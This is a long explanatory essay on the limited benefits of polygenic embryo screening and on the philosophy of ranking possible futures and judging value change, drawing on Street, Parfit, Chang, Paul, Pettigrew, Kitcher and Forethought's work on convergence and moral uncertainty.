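Clinics can test embryos for diseases caused by a single gene, such as cystic fibrosis. Height, intelligence and most common diseases depend on thousands of variants, so testing firms give each embryo a polygenic score like those Kong and colleagues calculated for Icelanders.

Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated that choosing the embryo with the highest score would add about 2.5 centimetres of height or 2.5 IQ points on average. They also looked at large families with grown children. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* reports that the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven of 28 families, and was shorter than the family average in five.

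The gains are small, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a score explains 5% of the variation in IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points. People one standard deviation above average on the score will, on average, be √0.05 × 15, or about 3.4 points, above average in IQ. Scores among embryos from the same parents have half the variance of scores among strangers, so one standard deviation among them corresponds to 3.4 ÷ √2, or about 2.4 points. The highest-scoring of five embryos is typically 1.16 standard deviations above their average, a gain of about 2.8 IQ points.

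| Embryos to choose from | Average IQ gain if the score explains 5% | Average IQ gain if it explains 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 8.9 |

Going from five embryos to twenty adds less than two points when the score explains 5% of the variation. A better score helps more, but it must explain four times as much variation to double the gain.

These figures are optimistic. They hold only if scores predict differences between siblings as well as between strangers, which they usually don't, partly because scores also reflect differences between families' circumstances. The chosen embryo must also become a baby. *PEStimate*, which presents an online calculator for the effects of screening on disease, accounts for failed implantation and concludes that earlier models overestimated the benefits.

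Later estimates are similar to those of 2019. Polyakov (2026), in *Want a tall, smart child?*, estimates a likely benefit of perhaps a few IQ points and 1 to 3 centimetres of height. The blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* calculates a deliberately generous upper limit of about 6 IQ points for a couple with ten embryos.

The benefits of screening embryos for disease can sound much larger than they are. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) gives the example of type 1 diabetes in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025). Screening might cut a child's risk by 35%. But only 0.34% of Americans have the disease, so the risk would fall by 0.12 percentage points, and more than 800 couples would have to screen their embryos to prevent one case. For breast cancer, *A context-specific evaluation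 of polygenic embryo screening* compared choosing embryos by their genetic score with the usual grading of embryo quality. The embryos chosen by the two methods typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and nobody knows whether that would noticeably affect a child's health.

ASRM concluded that clinics should not offer polygenic screening for now, and that selecting for traits such as intelligence is outside the scope of reproductive medicine. Polyakov adds that couples who could conceive without IVF would take on its known risks, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy and premature birth, for an unproven benefit. Selecting for educational achievement might also raise the chance of bipolar disorder, because some genes affect both.

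### Who would use it

Firms sell the tests anyway. According to Polyakov, the American company Nucleus Genomics offers to screen embryos for up to 2,000 traits and has put up posters in New York with the slogan "Have your best baby". Noema's *Optimized Offspring* describes a sample report from the company's app that lists a child's likely height, eye colour and muscle strength, along with "IQ: +2 points". According to Live Science (2026), Herasight also sells the tests, and Britain, Germany and France have banned polygenic selection, although loopholes remain. Australian companies don't offer the tests, but Polyakov notes that parents there can send a sample abroad, so parents could get around Glover's veto, which applies only within a country.

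For now, the effect on the population would be tiny, because only 2 or 3% of American babies are born through IVF. If all their parents selected for IQ and gained 2.5 points, the average for the whole generation would rise by less than a tenth of a point. The effect could grow if IVF became easier or the scores much better. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) expects use of embryo selection to grow despite the uncertainty, because parents want desirable traits. Ishii suggests that governments consider a ban, perhaps with a later exception for serious diseases that appear late in life.

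Surveys suggest many people would use embryo screening. In a survey described in Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF*, nearly three-quarters of American adults supported screening for health conditions, but only about a third approved of it for traits unrelated to disease.

Awad, Colombatto and colleagues (2026), in *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, suspected people might not act on that distinction. They asked 735 Americans whether they would test embryos for four conditions or traits. They gave another 732 people the test results for pairs of embryos and asked them to pick one from each pair.

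| | Would test for it | Fall in an embryo's chance of selection if its risk was above average |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

People were less willing to ask about IQ and antisocial behaviour than about heart disease, but once they had the information they used it almost as much. Poor eyesight, a medical condition, put them off far less than antisocial behaviour did. A sample of 623 people in China showed the same pattern, with slightly larger gaps.

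The University of Oxford's announcement of the results, *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*, warns that the choices were hypothetical and that the scenarios made the predictions look more reliable than they are. It adds that this survey asked about avoiding low IQ, while earlier ones asked about selecting for high IQ, which may explain much of the greater support for testing in this survey. The similar answers from two very different countries are some evidence that separate choices would converge, at least on what to avoid, but people who reject the same embryo may still disagree about which of the others is best.

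## Whether there is a correct answer about which future is better

Whole futures are no easier to rank than embryos. Four standards, each with sensible defenders, put the three invented futures in four different orders.

| Standard | Future A | Future B | Future C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total well-being | 10 billion × 6 = 60 billion | 5 billion × 9 = 45 billion | 1 trillion × 1 × 10% = 100 billion | C, A, B |
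| Expected average well-being | 6 | 9 | 1 × 10% = 0.1 | B, A, C |
| Closeness to present human life | People much like us | Altered people | Digital successors | A, B, C |
| Highest achievement | Much like ours | The greatest of the three | Considerable | B, C, A |

The 10% is the chance that the successors in Future C are conscious. If they aren't, that future counts as zero in the average. The last two rows follow from how the example describes the futures.

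Every future ranks first by some standard and last by another. B ranks first by two standards, but that doesn't show that it is the best, because whoever chooses the standards decides which future ranks first most often. If we added the number of inhabitants and the complexity of their organisation as standards, C would probably rank first by three.

### Disagreements about facts and about value

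Some of this disagreement is about facts. C has more expected total well-being than A only if the chance that the successors are conscious is above 6%, since 6% of a trillion is 60 billion. Two people who care only about total well-being will therefore rank A and C differently if one puts the chance at 5% and the other at 10%. A good enough theory of consciousness would bring them to agree. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, gives the more familiar example of euthanasia, where two people may disagree about legalising it only because they expect different consequences.

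Other disagreements would remain even with complete information. If we knew exactly how every inhabitant feels, we could still disagree about whether to add up their well-being or average it. People who add it up can also disagree about how high well-being must be before a life adds value. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes "critical-level" views, on which a life adds value only so far as its well-being exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level makes the world worse. The table gives the results in billions. A critical level of zero gives the ordinary total.

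| Critical level | Future A | Future B | Future C (expected) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 45 | 100 | C |
| 2 | 40 | 35 | −100 | A |
| 4 | 20 | 25 | −300 | B |

Which future is better depends on which of these levels we choose. If the level is 2, a life at 1 makes the world worse, even though whoever is living it is glad to be alive. A level of zero implies that enough lives barely worth living can outweigh ten billion good ones. Both implications are hard to accept, and nothing we could discover about digital minds would settle which level to choose.

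People also disagree about what the well-being scores should measure, which could be pleasure, getting what you want, or a list of goods that includes things like friendship. At the moment these theories mostly lead to similar advice, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that they would diverge if people could design new kinds of being. A creature in permanent bliss, with no friends and nothing to do, might score 10 if well-being is pleasure and close to zero if it is a list of goods. Giving the altered people of Future B a 9 therefore requires choosing between the theories.

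### When neither future is better

Many people who can't decide between A and B don't really think the two are equally good, though they sometimes conclude that they must be. Suppose that A+ is just like Future A except that its people have a slightly higher well-being of 6.1. A+ is clearly better than A, so if A and B were equal, A+ would have to be better than B. But many people who were torn between A and B would be just as torn between A+ and B.

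They might say instead that A and B are incomparable, meaning that neither is better, they aren't equal, and no other comparison holds between them. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks this conclusion is premature. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argued that two things can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal.

One of her examples compares Mozart and Michelangelo as creative artists. Mozart was clearly better than a hopeless painter whom Chang calls Talentlessi. A long series of painters, each very slightly better than the one before, could run from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. Chang argued that such a tiny improvement could never turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones. So Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, and if neither is better and they aren't equal, some fourth relation must hold between them.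 The same reasoning works for futures. B is clearly better than a version of A in which everyone's well-being is 0.1, and we can raise that figure to 6 in steps as small as we like.

Many philosophers reject parity. John Broome has argued that "better than" is vague in these cases, much as "bald" is. As A improves, there is no sharp point at which it overtakes B, and over some range it is neither true nor false that A is better. Others think that either one of the two is better or they are equal, and we don't know which.

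If A and B are on a par, choosing either one is not a mistake. This doesn't require subjectivism, since a moral realist can hold that it is true, regardless of what anyone thinks, that neither future is better. But a series of such choices can still do harm. If A+ is better than A but also on a par with B, a society could move from A+ to B and, some generations later, from B to A. Neither move would be to something worse, but the society would end up worse off than it started.

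### Does the answer depend on what we value?

Most philosophers seem to think that moral questions have true answers. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked nearly 1,800 philosophers for their views, and about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism while 26% favoured anti-realism. They were much more divided about which moral theory is right. About 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% deontology, which starts from duties and rights, and 31% consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. (They could choose more than one.)

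The figure for realism is hard to interpret because philosophers use the word in both a broad and a narrow sense. The figures for moral theories matter because a deontologist could agree that B is the best future and still think that nobody may force people into it.

Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, has made one of the best-known arguments against the kind of realism on which value doesn't depend on our attitudes. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues roughly as follows:

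1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists must therefore say whether this influence had any connection with the independent truths about value that they believe in.
3. If it had none, our values could match those truths only by an extraordinary coincidence, so most of our value judgements are probably false.
4. If it had some, realists must explain the connection, and their obvious explanation is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise the truths. But this is a poor scientific explanation, because a better one is available.
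5. So realists must accept either that we know almost nothing about value or a bad piece of biology.

Her main evidence for the first step is that the most widespread value judgements are the ones that selection would favour. Nearly everyone thinks they should help their own children before strangers and return favours. We can imagine creatures with the opposite values, who treat danger as a reason to go ahead and kindness as a reason for revenge, but they wouldn't leave many descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull to help others who have groomed them or shared food with them.

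Street thinks that natural selection acted on tendencies simpler than moral beliefs, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and that culture and reasoning later built on these tendencies. But she thinks our considered moral views would still have been different if we had evolved like lions, whose males often kill cubs fathered by other males.

If selection had no connection with the truth about value, relying on our values would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. It might get there, but only by luck. One could reply that people have thought critically about their values for thousands of years, which is like having a compass. Street answers that we can criticise a value only by relying on other values. If selection distorted all of them, we have only been checking unreliable judgements against each other.

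Selection might instead have favoured people who could recognise what was valuable, much as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street calls this the "tracking account" and compares it with an account that needs no independent truths about value. On the second account, people who valued their children looked after them and so had more descendants, whether or not children really are valuable. A value judgement would then work like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, by connecting a situation with a useful response. Street thinks the second account is simpler and clearer, and better explains why people value what they do.

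The badness of pain may depend on our attitudes, although pain can look like a better case for the realist because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug and comes to enjoy the sensation that used to hurt. He should still let the leg heal, because he needs it to walk, but it's hard to see what reason he has to get rid of the sensation. If we say the sensation is no longer pain because he doesn't mind it, then the badness of pain depends on minding it, which is an attitude.

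Many realists could accept this without giving up much. They can say that a sensation is bad partly because someone dislikes it, but that it is bad whether or not anyone judges it to be. On this view, a man under torture would be wrong if he sincerely believed that his suffering didn't matter.

### How realists reply

In 2010 the Israeli philosopher David Enoch gave one of the strongest replies. He granted that selection didn't favour people for recognising truths about value, but he denied that this makes the match between our values and those truths a coincidence. Selection gave us values that promote survival, so if survival is at least somewhat good, our values will tend to favour something good, even though its goodness played no part in the process.

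The usual objection is that Enoch assumes survival is good, when such value judgements are what is in doubt. He can fairly answer that nobody can check all their moral beliefs without relying on some of them, just as nobody can check their eyesight without looking at something. But his argument would also work for creatures with very different values. Street imagines beings like social insects, who value their own survival only so far as it serves the community. They could assume that the community's success is what matters, and would then conclude that selection had guided them to the truth.

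Derek Parfit replied to Street in *On What Matters* (2011). He argued that natural selection gave people a general ability to reason because it was useful, and that they then used it to discover truths that were no use to their ancestors, such as those of higher mathematics. He thought people could discover moral truths in the same way. He also thought selection doesn't easily explain some moral beliefs, such as the belief that everyone's well-being matters equally.

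Parfit's reply works much better for some values than for others. Of the four standards in the table, closeness to present human life is probably the easiest to explain by selection, since animals that favour their own kind often leave more descendants. A realist who relies on Parfit's reply should therefore be more suspicious of that standard than of total well-being.

Other realists dispute more of Street's argument. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers the claim that, roughly, pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. He concludes that realists have a tenable answer whether the claim is true or false, so the dilemma gives them no new reason to worry about moral knowledge.

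*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common reply, that Street's argument would prove too much. If it shows that our reasons for acting depend on our attitudes, it should show the same about our reasons for believing. But a fossil is surely a reason to believe in dinosaurs whatever anyone's attitudes are. This is a good reply if the two kinds of reason are alike. They may not be, because it is easy to see why selection would favour people who judge evidence accurately. Someone who misjudges the evidence that a lion is nearby may be killed.

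Street's own view reverses the realist's explanation. Selection, culture and much else gave us our values, and what is valuable for us is whatever we would still value after testing all of these against one another and against the facts. Philosophers call this end point "reflective equilibrium". Broken bones are bad because we mind breaking them and would still mind after reflection, so it's no surprise that our values match the truth about value. A person can still be mistaken, for example if he thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment but would give up that belief on full reflection.

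On this view, "is B better than A?" can have a correct answer for you even if you don't know it yet. But people who start with different values might reach different answers without any of them being wrong. Whether humanity could have one answer would then depend on whether people's values would converge.

### Would people agree if they thought for long enough?

Assadi describes three ways people might come to agree. Their disagreements might be mostly about facts, as when a socialist and a conservative want similar things but disagree about which policies will produce them. If realism is true and people can investigate moral facts, they might come to agree about morality as they have about much of physics. Even if subjectivism is true, people might reach the same values by improving their own in the same way. Assadi thinks agreement is less likely under subjectivism, because people might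 improve their values by different methods or get different results from the same one.

Rough agreement would be enough if many different futures were nearly as good as the best, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think few are. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best one humanity could realistically reach. They count a future as half as good if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction.

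One of their reasons is that value may depend on several things multiplied together, such as happiness, freedom and variety, so that one serious failure removes most of the value. Suppose there are five such factors, each scored between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth averages 0.74, but its value is only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.07. A future that scores 0.74 on all five has a value of 0.22. If the scores are random, even a future better than three-quarters of the others has a value of only about 0.03.

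That depends on whether value multiplies in this way. Moorhouse and MacAskill also test their claim on what they call "common-sense utopia", where a hundred billion people live very happily in peace and freedom, with hardly any suffering among animals. Most people would probably choose this future over a coin toss between something even better and extinction. By the definition, they would then have to say it is more than half as good as the best future.

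Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it's surprisingly hard to find a plausible theory that agrees. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a society confined to our solar system would achieve almost nothing compared with one that filled the 20 billion galaxies they say we could affect. If value has a limit, scale matters less, but other problems appear. If we count good and bad separately and put the same limit on each, a civilisation spread across all those galaxies could fall short because of a single star system's worth of misery. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, a universe with a million galaxies of happiness and a million of misery is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia would then make it mostly great, which seems absurd.

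These are problems for anyone who thinks a near-best future is easy to reach. But most people are surer about the coin toss than about any theory of how value grows with the number of galaxies. They could reasonably conclude that nobody has found the right theory yet, not that a hundred billion happy people would be a near-total failure. The method also rules out parity, because it assumes that, of any two futures, either one is better or they are equal.

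If the target is narrow, people need to agree about a lot to reach it together, and Forethought doubts they would. Nearly everyone approves of health and wealth, but these are useful whatever else a person wants. Once people had plenty of both, they would still have to decide what to do with them. Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy until the American government pressed it to stop, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

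Most people have also done very little moral reflection so far, and views that are close now could end up far apart after much more of it. Similarly, two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. AI advisers much cleverer than people might correct people's mistakes about facts and logic, but people could choose advisers who share their starting assumptions, or ignore the advice.

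Past moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, is weak evidence that people are already converging on the truth. The history that led to these changes also shaped the values we judge them by, so we would probably have approved of wherever it led. Forethought adds that past reforms often happened because the victims protested, which chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do.

Subjectivists have a further reason for doubt. Even if two people both came to believe that only happiness matters, they would still have to agree about which experiences are best, including ones nobody has had, and about what kinds of brain or computer could produce them. They might also reflect in different ways. One might give up any intuition that conflicted with a simple theory, while the other kept the intuition and rejected the theory.

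Forethought puts more hope in bargaining. If most people wanted something like common-sense utopia and a minority wanted as many happy beings as possible, the majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Likewise, people who favour A and people who favour C needn't be rivals if there is room for both.

Bargaining works badly when people want the same resources for incompatible purposes, as when two groups both care about worship but follow different gods. It also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who cares nothing about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless someone who does care gives in. MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be, and he now says 5 to 10%. These are personal guesses that rely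 on the same disputed way of measuring value.

### Choosing without a settled answer

Some futures are worse than others by every standard on the list. Imagine a Future D with five billion altered people, each with a well-being of 5, who achieve less than we have. Its total well-being is 25 billion and its average is 5, and its people are less like us than those of Future A. So A is better than D by all four standards. Someone can prefer A to D without knowing which standard is right or whether that depends on anyone's attitudes.

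This kind of comparison is safe, but it settles few cases, because none of A, B and C is worse than another by every standard. Even if we knew that nobody in Future C was conscious, the comparison wouldn't rule it out. C would come last by total, average and closeness, but it would still achieve more than Future A, unless achievements count only when someone can appreciate them. The result also depends on which standards we include, since an environmentalist who wanted fewer people might prefer D to A.

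People who can't settle on one standard could weight each by how likely they think it is to be right, then choose the future with the highest weighted score. But the standards use different units. Total well-being here runs into billions, while average well-being cannot exceed ten, so if we added the weighted scores as they are, the total would determine the choice. We first have to put them on a common scale.

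Suppose someone is 55% confident that total well-being is the right standard and 45% confident that average well-being is. She could score the worst of the three futures 0 and the best 1 on each standard, or she could score extinction 0 and the best future 1.

| Common scale | Future A | Future B | Future C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of the three = 0, best = 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Extinction = 0, best of the three = 1 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

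Future C drops from first to last, although neither the facts nor her confidence in each standard has changed. B does better on the second scale because she gives it some credit for its 45 billion units of well-being. On the first scale, it scored zero because it had the smallest total.

Moorhouse and MacAskill found much the same when they compared two larger gambles. The cautious option offered a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with the rest split between extinction and a near-best future. The ambitious one offered a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of something terrible. They divided their confidence equally among three utilitarian theories that differ over whether there are limits to how good or bad an outcome can be. When they assumed that the difference in value between the best future and extinction is the same under all three theories,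 the cautious option scored much higher, and the ambitious one scored far below extinction. When they scaled the theories so that their values varied by the same amount across possible outcomes, the two options had similar scores. A third method, which compares the theories in pairs to find judgements they share, strongly favoured the ambitious option.

Some scales are easier to reject than others. If we set the scale by the best and worst futures humanity could reach, a theory's influence depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. With this scale, the discovery would have cut the influence of theories without an upper limit to less than a billionth of what it had been, even though it was no evidence against them. But several scales still seem reasonable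 after we reject the bad ones.

Heylighen doubts that anyone could complete such a calculation for a real decision, because people rely on more criteria than they can list, let alone weigh. He cites the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who held that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits rather than maximising a single score. A limit such as "at least a 50% chance that the inhabitants are conscious" would rule out C but would not rank A and B.

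The choice of scale matters less when a change would make a future much better by one standard and only slightly worse by the others. Suppose the digital successors in Future C left one planet in a thousand for people like us. This would be a great improvement for someone who cares about closeness to present human life, and it would lower total well-being by about a tenth of a percent, possibly less, because the people on those planets would certainly be conscious.

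## Whether present values can judge the values and beings that replace them

All the standards used to rank Futures A, B and C came from people alive now. The altered people of Future B might rank the three differently, and they would probably be glad to have been altered. Because most people prefer their own values, present people will tend to condemn a change that replaces those values, and the people it produces will tend to approve of it. Neither judgment is neutral, and a third party would also judge by their own values.

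In *Genesis Revisited*, Ruse (1984) considered what we should want if we could completely redesign our descendants. He noted that someone who thought human nature could take any form might not be able to rely on today's criteria, since these could change too. Ruse himself concluded that our ideal of perfection has to be human, "because human ideals are all we have". We can only judge by ideals that humans hold, but those ideals don't have to favour humans as they are. Ruse wrote that he would be the first to advocate switching from eyesight to pheromones (the chemical signals many insects use) if someone convinced him we would be better off with them.

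### Choosing to become someone else

People face a small version of this problem in their own lives. The philosopher L. A. Paul illustrates it in *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). Suppose you could permanently become a vampire. All your friends have done it. They drink only the blood of cows and chickens, and they say they would never go back. Paul thinks relying on their word alone would be suspect, because they now have the preferences of vampires. You can't work out the answer for yourself either, because nobody knows what being a vampire is like until they are one.

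The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a transformative experience as one that teaches you something you could not have learned without it and changes your core preferences or goals. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. Others have added religious and political conversion, which are closer to the value change at issue here.

Some critics think we can know more in advance than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence about what it is like to be a parent. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination could use the experience of babysitting to imagine being a parent. These are good replies about parenthood, but even if you knew exactly what a vampire's life was like, you would still have to decide whether to judge it by your own tastes or a vampire's.

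Paul advises choosing according to whether you want to discover who you will become. That seems reasonable for someone deciding whether to have a child. It is much less reasonable for a generation choosing on behalf of its descendants, because other people would have to live with the result.

In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) thinks we probably have no alternative to choosing by our present values. He also thinks those values are less rigid than the puzzle makes them seem. People who train as doctors expect their priorities to change, and many want them to. Societies can be open to change too. Blackford suggests that if our ancestors had foreseen how many sexual taboos and reasons for going to war we would give up, they might have prevented changes that we now think were good.

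Openness has limits, though. A medical student can watch doctors at work, but nobody has yet undergone "radical enhancement", which would raise people's abilities far beyond what is now humanly possible. Blackford compares it to going to Europe to "find yourself", but with much more at risk. He therefore recommends starting with moderate enhancements and stopping regularly to take stock.

Changing in small steps and reviewing each one would catch many mistakes, but each generation would judge by values that the previous step had already altered. Every generation could approve of the next small step even if the steps together led to an outcome that the first generation would have hated. It would help to keep a record of what the first generation wanted, and to ask at each stage why people no longer want it.

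### Counting future values as well as present ones

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, proposes a compromise between the two verdicts. He compares a person to a company made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. He argues that the present self should make decisions using its own beliefs about what will happen but a weighted average of what all the selves value.

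One of his examples is Aneri, who is choosing between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. Conservation suits her better now. But people tend to adopt values that fit their jobs, so if she joins the police, she will come to care more about conformity and will fit that job slightly better than she would have fit conservation. The scores behind this comparison are invented.

| | Present Aneri's score | Score from the self she would become in that job | Average, equal weights |
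|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation officer | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Police officer | 4 | 8 | 6 |

With equal weights, she should choose conservation. The police would be the better choice only if her present self had less than a quarter of the weight.

If Aneri joined the police, she would probably be glad she had. Pettigrew argues that she shouldn't base her decision on this. He compares two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, chocolate slightly less, and then you get the chocolate ice cream. Either pill makes you prefer chocolate, so you would wish for the other dessert on the first menu but not on the second. The first menu is still obviously better, because you get something you love. Pettigrew concludes that we should compare how much each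 future self would like what she gets, and ignore what she thinks of the alternative.

The same applies to whole populations. We learn little from the fact that the people of Future B would prefer B to A. It matters more how well people's lives in each future would go by their own values.

Pettigrew's method is harder to apply to descendants than to one person's future selves. He suggests giving more weight to selves who are closely connected to the present one, for instance because they share its memories or values. Distant descendants with very different values would then count for almost nothing, so the method would nearly always favour present values. If everyone counted equally instead, Future C's trillion digital successors, if conscious, would outnumber the roughly eight billion people alive now by more than 100 to one. But they would exist only if we chose Future C, so choosing it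 would create the majority that approved of it. The method could also favour beings who are very easy to please, such as the people in Glover's example who want only what they already have.

### Three tests for an improvement

We can also ask how and why people's values changed, instead of counting how many people like the result. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, a paper about designing institutions and AI systems to serve what people value, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual models of preference cannot answer this question, because they record what people prefer but not why. In these models, a society that rejects slavery looks much like one that switches from tea to coffee. The paper aims to distinguish changes that people reach by reconsidering what is important, and would endorse after more thought, from changes produced by pressure or manipulation.

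That suggests first asking whether the people affected would endorse the process if they knew how it worked. It isn't enough for them to be pleased afterwards. Pettigrew describes this problem with "nudges", which steer people's choices without forcing them. A common test of a nudge is whether the person nudged considers it legitimate. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that if a nudge leads someone into a transformative experience, she may approve of it only because the experience changed her values. So we should also ask what people would have thought of the process before they went through it.

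A second test is whether the new value resolves a conflict among the old ones or corrects an error they relied on. A third is whether the change removes an identifiable wrong.

The third test comes from Philip Kitcher, a philosopher at Columbia, who thinks of moral progress as progress "from" problems rather than "to" an ideal. Doctors have made progress by curing diseases, without needing a picture of the perfectly healthy human being. In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher starts with people's complaints about how others treat them. He asks whether a complaint would hold up in a discussion that included everyone affected, got the facts right and looked for an outcome they could all live with. Someone can use this test without knowing whether A or B is the best future.

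Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell also describe moral progress without assuming a final goal in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They recognise several kinds of progress, such as when people stop condemning harmless behaviour like sex before marriage, or start condemning cruelty they used to accept. They focus mostly on how people come to care about outsiders. They argue that humans evolved to be suspicious of strangers when there are signs of disease, violence or scarcity, and that people can be much more inclusive when they are safe. Moral progress therefore depends partly on conditions such as public health and peace, and it can be reversed.

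If people come to care more about strangers because they feel safe, that change can still pass the first test. Fear makes people bad at judging who is dangerous, and most people who understood this would rather form their view of foreigners without fear.

### The rejection of slavery

British campaigners against the slave trade relied heavily on evidence. Olaudah Equiano published an account of his own enslavement in 1789, and nearly 400,000 people signed petitions against the trade in 1792. Most of us would endorse changing our minds after hearing from people who had suffered, and the enslaved, who had the most at stake, clearly wanted to be heard.

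American slaveholders are a harder case for the first test, because they gave up slavery only after losing a war, which changed the law without persuading many of them. But the old values depended on methods that are much harder to endorse. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, and in 1835 a mob in Charleston broke into the post office and burned abolitionist pamphlets. Few people who learned that others had kept the evidence from them would endorse forming their opinions that way.

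By the second test, rejecting slavery corrected errors such as the physician Samuel Cartwright's 1851 claim that enslaved people who ran away were mentally ill. It also resolved the conflict between owning people and declaring that all men are created equal. But people could also resolve that conflict by rejecting equality. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, said that the founders had been wrong about equality and that the new government rested on the opposite idea. Stephens had false beliefs about Black people, so he still fails the test. But someone who didn't care about them could defend slavery without making a factual mistake or contradicting himself.

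The third test gives the clearest result. Enslaved people complained that their owners whipped them, worked them to exhaustion and sold their children. Slaveholders would have thought this treatment terrible if they had suffered it themselves. Their own main complaint was that abolition took away their property, and Parliament paid British slaveholders £20 million in compensation and the freed people nothing. But the discussion Kitcher imagines could hardly have ended with the enslaved agreeing to stay enslaved, whereas the owners could live without slaves, as they later did.

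These tests are not neutral, because they assume that people shouldn't deceive one another, that contradictions are a problem and that suffering matters. But slaveholders cared about all these things too, at least when they were the ones affected, so we can criticise the old value partly by standards its own defenders accepted. This becomes harder as more values change together, and if they all changed at once, we would be in the situation Lewis feared.

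### Indoctrination

Nazi Germany also changed the values of millions of children, and many of them sincerely approved of the change. The government banned rival youth groups, made membership of the Hitler Youth compulsory and punished people who spoke against it. The process depended on keeping children from hearing opposing views. Many parents objected beforehand, and many former members were horrified afterwards to learn what the regime had hidden from them.

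It fails the other tests too. One arithmetic textbook said that a mental asylum cost 6 million marks and asked how many houses at 15,000 marks each the country could have built instead. The arithmetic is sound, but the exercise teaches children to think of patients as a waste of money. If it worked, they would feel less conflict between sympathy and loyalty to the state, but only because they had lost some of their sympathy, and nobody had shown that sympathy to be a mistake. The new values also helped the state commit a wrong rather than remove one, since it went on to murder patients in such institutions.

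A gentler kind of indoctrination is harder to rule out. Suppose a government secretly gives badly paid servants a drug that makes them content with their work.

| Change in values | Would those affected endorse the process? | Does it resolve a conflict or correct an error? | Does it remove a wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting slavery | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Joining the Hitler Youth | No, if they knew how it worked | No | No |
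| Making servants content with a secret drug | Not beforehand | It ends a conflict without correcting anything | No, it only stops the complaints |
| Designing servants to be content from birth | Perhaps | There was no earlier conflict | Disputed |

The drug fails the tests because the servants' old complaint was a good one and they would not have agreed to lose it. But servants designed to be content never had a complaint, and they might still approve after learning how they came to be that way. Someone who thinks this wrongs them has to rely on a view about what a good life is, or on Habermas's objection that nobody should decide in advance what another person is to be. The tests work best when some people remember the old values and can compare them with the new.

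### Letting someone else undo the change

Bostrom has suggested a "safety pact", in which you give people you trust the power to reverse a change to your mind if they believe it has altered you in a way you would not have approved of beforehand. An uploaded mind could copy itself before the change and appoint the copy as overseer for a limited period.

Suppose you take a treatment that improves your concentration but also makes you lose interest in your friends. You say that you don't miss them and have never been happier. The vampires gave the same kind of testimony, but here someone who has seen the effects and hasn't undergone the change can decide whether to undo it.

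Under the pact, a person's old values determine which changes are reversed. If Southern planters in 1800 had made pacts to reverse any doubts they later had about slavery, their friends would have turned repentant planters back into slaveholders. An overseer could avoid this by asking why the person changed. The overseer would let a planter keep a view he had reached by reading Equiano, but would reverse a new prejudice caused by a faulty implant. But the overseer would then be applying tests like the three above, and would need a good deal of discretion.

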